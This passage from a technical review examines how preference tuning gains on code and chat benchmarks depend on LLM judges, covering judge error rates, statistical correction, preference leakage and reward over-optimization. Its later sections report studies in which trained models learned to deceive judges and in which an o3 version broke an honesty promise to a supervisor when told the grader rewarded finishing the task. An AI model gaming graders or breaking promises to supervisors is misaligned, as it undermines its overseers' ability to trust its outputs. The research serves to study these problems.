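| MBPP+ (378) | 234 | 238 | 236 | 238 | 240 |
| BigCodeBench, full set (1,140) | 406 | 410 | 418 | 418 | 404 |
| BigCodeBench Hard (148) | 15 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench (268) | 27 | 30 | 31 | 34 | 30 |

On BigCodeBench Hard, the score rose from 0.115 with KTO to 0.128 with STEP-KTODER, a difference of two problems. Nechnech and colleagues report this as an 11.3% improvement. For a smaller Qwen model, an 11.5% improvement amounted to one problem.

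The gains are small but consistent. STEP-KTODER solved one or two more problems than KTO on BigCodeBench Hard with all four models tested, and one to three more on LiveCodeBench. It also stayed ahead on both benchmarks when the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a lucky training run, but the benchmark problems may still happen to favor STEP-KTODER.

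### Replacing the tests with a judge

Nechnech and colleagues then examined whether they needed to run the functions. They gave GPT-5.4 mini a set of 88,469 functions, each with its tests, and asked whether each function would pass.

| Result of running the tests | Judge predicted a pass | Judge predicted a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Failed | 5.9% | 94.1% |

The judge agreed with the test results 73.2% of the time overall, but on only 52.2% of working functions compared with 94.1% of faulty ones. The overall figure also depends on the sample, which was split about evenly between the two. In the training data, functions that passed outnumbered those that failed by about 2.5 to 1. At that ratio, the same judge would agree with the tests only 64% of the time, less than the 71% achieved by labeling every function as correct. More than half of the functions it marked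 as faulty would actually work.

The judge was wrong about what would happen when the code ran. It could see the tests, so it can't have been applying stricter requirements that the tests left out.

Training on the judge's labels reduced the BigCodeBench Hard score from 19 problems to 14, below both KTO and the untuned model. The model also solved about 14 fewer problems on the full BigCodeBench and four fewer on LiveCodeBench, although it gained two on MBPP+. Labels for whole programs still came from tests, so the wrong function labels alone caused these losses. Only one run used the judge's labels, but the BigCodeBench Hard score was the same in all three runs with test labels, so a fall of five problems is probably more than training noise.

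The prompt may have made GPT-5.4 mini a worse judge by requiring the label before the one-sentence reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested both orders on reviews of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for three models that gave short answers. Telling them to trace the code step by step didn't help if the verdict still came first.

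### How other judges do on code

The largest comparison of judges on code is Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *CodeJudgeBench* (2025). Each of its 5,352 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer. The judge has to pick the correct one without running any code, so guessing would score 50%. The tasks are based on LiveCodeBench problems and cover writing code, repairing it and predicting the right output for a test.

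| Judge | Reasons at length first | Writing code (%) | Repairing code (%) | Test outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Self-Taught 70B | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |

Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught 70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta had trained specifically to judge. The test-output task was the hardest, which fits GPT-5.4 mini's trouble predicting test results.

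Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Grading each program alone avoids this problem but produces many ties. When ten judges gave each program a score from 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect programs tied in 37% to 60% of pairs.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. QwQ-32B picked the correct program 88% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written both, but only 61% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Most judges did worse on Gemini's code, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. But a general difference in difficulty doesn't explain why QwQ led another judge, RM-R1-32B, by 15 points on Claude's code and by only 2 on Gemini's. This is a problem for studies of preference tuning, because tuning can change how a model writes code and therefore how accurately a judge grades it.

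CodeJudgeBench always includes one correct answer, so it can't show how often a judge would reject every program it sees. Mahmud's benchmark shows judges one Verilog module at a time, from 114 matched pairs of correct and faulty modules. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 rejected the most, and GPT-5.4 rejected 29%. Some rejections cited requirements that weren't in the specification. Taking the majority of five votes from one model didn't help, because the votes were nearly always identical.

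Newer judges reject correct code less often. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models rejected many correct Python programs, and rejected more when also asked to explain and fix the code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models. The table shows how often the models rejected programs that the benchmark labeled correct, under the original scoring.

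| Wrongful rejections (%) | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Farrag's six models | 14.9 | 20.3 |

Some of the programs labeled correct were faulty. After Farrag corrected the labels, the new models' rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%, and they accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for errors mainly in programs that a model had rejected. The programs were short functions, mostly from HumanEval and MBPP, which the models may have seen in training.

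### What a strict judge does to a measured gain

A judge that rejects correct code makes a real improvement look smaller. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $q_1$ the share of correct programs the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of faulty programs it rejects (its specificity). The judge then reports a pass rate of

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the correct programs that the judge accepts, and the second counts the faulty ones it accepts. For GPT-5.4 mini, $q_1$ was 0.522 and $q_0$ was 0.941. If tuning raises the true pass rate from 80% to 90%, the pass rate measured with this judge rises from about 43% to 48%.

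The reported gain equals the true gain multiplied by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, known as Youden's index. The next table shows the gain several judges would report if the true gain were 10 points.

| Judge and task | Correct code accepted (%) | Faulty code rejected (%) | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, Python functions | 52.2 | 94.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1, Verilog | 41.2 | 98.2 | 3.9 |
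| Llama 3.3 70B, Verilog | 58.8 | 73.7 | 3.2 |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels | 96.3 | 99.0 | 9.5 |

If the error rates are known, solving the equation for $\theta$ recovers the true pass rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For a reported rate of 42.9%, this formula gives $(0.429 + 0.941 - 1)/0.463$, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to automated judges. Unlike the basic form of prediction-powered inference, the formula still works if the labeled sample used to measure the error rates has a different pass rate from the benchmark.

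### When the correction breaks down

The correction also magnifies uncertainty because it divides by $J$. Suppose researchers measure GPT-5.4 mini's error rates on 100 working and 100 faulty functions, then have it judge 1,000 new ones. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a corrected pass rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points. Testing 200 randomly chosen functions without a judge would give a standard error of 2.8 points. The most favourable case for the correction is a true score of 50% with unlimited judged examples. Even then, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and faulty answers must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise than the labeled sample alone.

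The problem is more serious if the judge's error rates differ between the two models being compared. Suppose tuning leaves the true pass rate at 80% but makes the code look more familiar, so the judge accepts 60% of correct functions instead of 52.2%. The reported pass rate rises from 43% to 49%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 93%, so tuning appears to have raised the true pass rate by 13 points.

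*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of error in real data, though with exam questions rather than code. On biology questions, $J$ ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 for one model's answers and from 0.38 to 0.53 for another's, depending on the judge. Using one set of error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Measuring error rates separately for each model avoids this, but it doubles the labeling and still leaves a wide margin of error when $J$ is low.

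The error rates must also describe the same kind of item as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that, in conversations, a judge's error rate for types of failure can't correct its rate for single turns. In code, GPT-5.4 mini's 52.2% is its acceptance rate for working functions. If it had to accept each of three working functions to accept a program, it would accept the program only 14% of the time, assuming its errors were independent, so the function-level rates can't correct a score for whole programs.

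### Tests can be wrong too

All these comparisons assume that test results are correct, but weak tests pass faulty programs, as HumanEval's did. In Jin and Chen's released data, the MBPP tests never ran because the code defined them without calling them, so 252 faulty programs were counted as passing.

Farrag reran the programs against stronger tests and still found 79 faulty ones among those that passed. One MBPP task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Its example wrongly gives 4 for an input of 5, since $4! = 24$ isn't divisible by 5.

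When a model writes the tests, they can again reject correct code. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 models wrote tests from the descriptions of HumanEval problems. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, although the same models were much better at judging solutions directly. Most of the bad tests had sensible inputs but wrong expected outputs. Newer models have similar trouble writing checkers for AI agents' work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), checkers written by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 correct cases.

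A known correct solution fixes much of this problem. Discarding every test suite that rejected the known solution cut wrongful rejections to 5% or less, but it also removed most of the suites. Replacing the wrong expected outputs with the known solution's outputs made 69% of one model's suites usable, up from 21%. STEP-KTODER also takes its expected outputs from a known solution, which helps explain why its model-written tests gave useful labels. Those tests could still miss faults. In one program, a wrong function passed because its only test used an empty input.

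### What a judge can add

A judge can notice a requirement that the tests don't cover. Farrag examined programs that passed the stronger tests but that at least one model rejected, and confirmed that 39 of them had defects nobody had yet identified. For 29 of the 39, a model that rejected the program had already named the defect. The defects often involved unusual inputs, such as negative numbers or very large integers.

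The explanations were also useful for ordinary bugs. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their suggested fixes passed the tests 93% of the time. But when they rejected a program that had passed the stronger tests, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run. A judge's objection is therefore most useful as a suggestion for a new test, which can show whether the program fails.

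A judge that can run code won't necessarily check its objections this way. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run Python while reviewing HumanEval programs. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own rewrite of the program it was supposed to check. The agent caught every faulty program but rejected 18% of those labeled correct.

Unlike correctness, readability always calls for a judgement. An automated judge can grade it cheaply, as in the CODAL grades for style and explanation, but evidence that the judge can recognise working code doesn't show that it agrees with programmers about what is easy to read.

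## Do the gains remain when a different judge does the grading?

Gains tend to shrink when the grader is not the model that labelled the training data. In one coding experiment, the gain from adding DPO after SFT almost disappeared. An unrelated judge is still only a partial check, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

### One model in two roles

When a strong model labels the preference pairs, the smaller model tuned on them learns the strong model's preferences, including any that have nothing to do with quality. If the same strong model or a closely related one then grades the benchmark, part of the score reflects how well the smaller model has learned those preferences. This can happen even when the judge never grades its own writing, so it is a separate problem from self-preference, which *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found in every judge it tested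 on medical questions.

GPT-4 sometimes graded its own answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset behind many of the AlpacaEval gains. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep these scores from simply reflecting style, the researchers included strong and weak models from the same series in the pool.

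Meng and colleagues tuned base models such as Mistral-7B on pairs from this dataset, in which GPT-4 had chosen the better answers and written some of them. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and judged the models' answers against them.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) deliberately used the same model to label the training pairs and grade AlpacaEval, so that the labels and the test would reward the same things. GPT-4 did both in one set of experiments, and Claude did both in another. After SFT on answers from the weaker GPT-3.5, DPO on the judge's labels could add more than 10 points to the win rate. But SFT on the judge's own answers did as well or better with every base model, so the labels may mostly have made up for weak example answers. However, both methods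 exposed the model to the judge's preferences, and no second judge graded the results.

### CodeLlama under two judges

*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) applies the UltraFeedback method to code, and it does use a second judge. Fourteen models wrote 40,000 answers to 10,000 programming instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each answer on one of five qualities, such as readability or efficiency. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to 9,500 of the instructions and used the pairs to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with DPO. The other 500 instructions became a benchmark, on which a judge grades each answer out of 10 against a reference answer.

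The table shows grades from both judges, using the same GPT-4 Turbo reference answers, next to scores from running the model's programs on HumanEval.

| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | Grade from GPT-3.5 Turbo (labelled the pairs) | Grade from GPT-4 Turbo | HumanEval pass@1 (%) | HumanEval+ pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| SFT | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2 | 45.6 |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3 | 35.8 |
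| SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1 | 36.7 |

Adding DPO after SFT raised the grade by 1.25 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, but by only 0.01 with GPT-4 Turbo. It also lowered the HumanEval score by 8 points, or about 13 problems. The judges disagreed on whether the fully tuned model was better than WizardCoder-33B, a much larger coding model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the tuned model higher (7.08 to 6.26), and GPT-4 Turbo scored it lower (5.85 to 6.75).

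Weyssow and colleagues conclude that tuning improved correctness as well as style. Compared with the original model it did, but the gain in correctness came from SFT, and DPO then reversed more than half of it. DPO without SFT looks better. It added 4 points on HumanEval and raised the grade from GPT-4 Turbo by 0.36 points, about a quarter of the 1.33-point increase when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge.

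GPT-4 Turbo isn't a fully independent judge either. GPT-4 wrote the roughly 100,000 answers used for SFT, the stage where GPT-4 Turbo scored the largest gain. Each judge therefore gave the larger gain to the stage that used its own model or a closely related one. Bias toward answers from similar models could produce that pattern, but so could better code, since HumanEval also favoured SFT.

Some evidence supports GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades. Two of the researchers graded 100 answers by hand, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grades matched theirs more closely than GPT-4's did on most of the five qualities. But all of those answers came from the fully tuned model, so this doesn't show whether a person would have noticed any improvement. On HumanEval+ solutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave passing and failing programs similar grades, while GPT-4 gave the passing ones clearly higher grades.

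### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours a model trained on data the judge generated. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model, called a student, on each set of answers. They compared the students two at a time on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, using the models that had written the training data as judges.

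If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right],\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give one student. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student 60% of the time. Each student then has a 60% win rate with its own judge and a 50% average across both judges. Since 60% is a fifth more than 50%, the score is 20%. Switching judges changes a student's win rate by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. In a direct comparison without ties, the score is at least as large as that change, so it is an upper limit on the combined effect of the two judges' biases.

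The results below are for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Source of the training data | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Answers written by a model trained on the judge's answers | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Answers written by a model from the judge's series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Answers written by a newer series from the same company | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
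| Preference labels from the judge, used for DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The last row matters most for preference tuning, because its students began with SFT on human-written data and the judges only chose between answers for DPO. The score fell to 5.2%, and the 2.7% on AlpacaEval is small enough to be chance. Students seem to pick up much less of a judge's preferences by learning from its choices than by copying its answers.

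If that result holds elsewhere, shared labels alone would account for a small part of the 10- to 25-point gains that preference tuning often produces on AlpacaEval 2. But the experiment separated the effect of shared labels from the effect of training on GPT-4's writing, and UltraFeedback combines them. Some of its chosen answers were written by GPT-4, and DPO makes the model more likely to write that way, so the true effect in such data could be larger than 5 points.

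One pair of judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage. The score for their students was −0.1% with Mistral-7B and 1.7% with Qwen2.5-14B. These judges may have no bias towards their own students, or they may have similar preferences. The score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, so it can't detect a preference they share. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 do share preferences, they might not be a useful check on each other.

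Style and formatting appear to account for much of the effect. When a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers their own students had written, but a small classifier trained for the task picked the correct one of three students 82% of the time. So asking a judge whether it recognises an answer is a poor test for leakage.

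### How measured reward and true quality part ways

Leakage is a fixed bias towards one kind of writing. A second problem grows with training, which keeps pushing the model towards whatever the judge or reward model scores highly. Researchers call this over-optimization when the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

The standard experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human labels, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against these smaller models. They then used the gold model to check whether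 the answers had really improved.

At first both rewards rose. Then the gold reward turned down while the smaller model's reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence from the starting model, $\alpha$ reflects how fast true quality first improves, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly over-optimization then reduces it. The gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for illustration, it peaks at 1.36 when KL is about 7 and returns to its starting level of zero when KL reaches 55. Best-of-$n$ sampling followed a similar curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d)$.

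Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the decline in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally, choosing high-scoring answers improves quality by half as much as it raises the score, on average. In the simplest case, with normally distributed errors, quality would still never fall. The decline suggests that training produced kinds of answers that the reward model consistently scored too high.

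Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the model from moving further, much as ending training early would have, but didn't improve the trade-off.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4, which had not supplied the labels, compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. The models' win rates rose and then fell as they moved further from the reference model. When that movement was only loosely limited, most models did best after a quarter of the data. CodeLlama was trained on CodeUltraFeedback for five passes, so over-optimization may also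 have contributed to its losses.

### Language models as the training judge

Over-optimization also appears when a language model grades the answers during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models to imitate its grades. They then used these smaller judges to train three language models with GRPO. When the training judge gave a grade without reasoning first, most models eventually reached its top grade of 9, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

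Close agreement with the gold judge did not predict whether a judge was safe to train against. One 14-billion-parameter judge, which graded without reasoning but had a custom rubric for each prompt, scored 89.7 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned at length scored 89.3. Models trained with the first judge over-optimized, while those trained with the second kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b.

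Even that improvement was misleading. The researchers read answers from one of the models trained with a reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of helping the user. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which gave this 8-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate of about 90% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts. GPT-4.1 had played no part in training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so it was not a wholly unrelated judge.

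In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) did test judges from other companies, on school mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen3-4B wrote solutions, judged them without seeing the right answer, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the same solutions. The last column of the table shows how much the model would seem to have improved according to each judge, calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers in one training run.

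| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (labelled the pairs) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 | 7 |

The true gain was zero. Using a judge from another family shrank the false gain by between two fifths and three quarters, but some of it remained with every judge. The judge's labels had caused the problem, not DPO itself. When the researcher ran DPO with labels based on the known answers instead, the model's accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that accuracy no longer widened.

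Zhou deliberately made the model inaccurate by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model leaves less room for inflation. When the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 9 points. The results are therefore more worrying for hard problems than for AlpacaEval's simple requests.

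Changing the judging procedure helped more than changing the judge. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before assessing the submitted one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 72%. This works only for problems with a single answer that the judge can find, which excludes most open-ended writing.

### Following what the grader wants

A model could also learn to act on its beliefs about how it is graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this in intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

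The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy was taught that the grader rewards a certain way of writing Python and that users prefer the alternative, and the other was taught the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style they were taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Other experiments compared the grader's preference with that of OpenAI's leadership, or with European law, instead of with users' preferences.

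Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, behaviour changed much less during training. In a separate test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
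|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

For the earlier version, the first belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. For the later one, it raised them nearly 70-fold.

This evidence concerns reinforcement learning, not preference tuning. The run used no preference pairs like those in DPO, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The same tendency could develop in PPO with a reward model, and is probably less likely in DPO on fixed pairs, but this study tested neither. It also doesn't show that models tuned on UltraFeedback score well on AlpacaEval because they infer who is judging.

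### Checking a gain independently

The simplest check is to grade the model before and after tuning with a judge that supplied neither its labels nor its training text. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, requires judges from a different company than the model being tested. For preference tuning, the judge must also come from a different company than the model that supplied the labels. Otherwise GPT-4 could grade a Llama model trained on GPT-4's labels.

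A new judge needs to grade both versions of the model, because some judges give higher scores overall than others, as Zhao and colleagues found when they scored one tuned model with two judges. Judges can agree more closely on rankings. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of how models handle difficult behaviour by students, three judges ranked 11 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Judges that agree on different models may still disagree on two versions of one model, because the main difference between the versions may be a learned style.

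Blind human votes don't depend on the judge that labelled the training data, and the SimPO-tuned Gemma-2-9B still showed gains in such votes on Chatbot Arena. These votes show that readers like the answers more, but they don't establish that the answers are more accurate.

A program can check code, mathematics and compliance with exact instructions. DPO raised Tülu 3 8B's scores on both AlpacaEval and IFEval, but the Olmo 3 instruct models gained a lot on judged benchmarks and hardly at all on IFEval. Their judged gains may still be real, because IFEval doesn't measure most of what makes an answer useful. CodeLlama's 8-point loss on HumanEval is harder to dismiss, since a program that fails its tests is of little use even if it is readable.

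Companies with enough users can also look at what people do with the answers. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes how JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used DPO to tune a code-completion model and evaluated its Mellum models with both benchmarks and usage data from its editors. Developers' decisions to keep or delete a suggestion don't depend on the labelling judge's preferences, though developers may keep code whose faults they haven't noticed.
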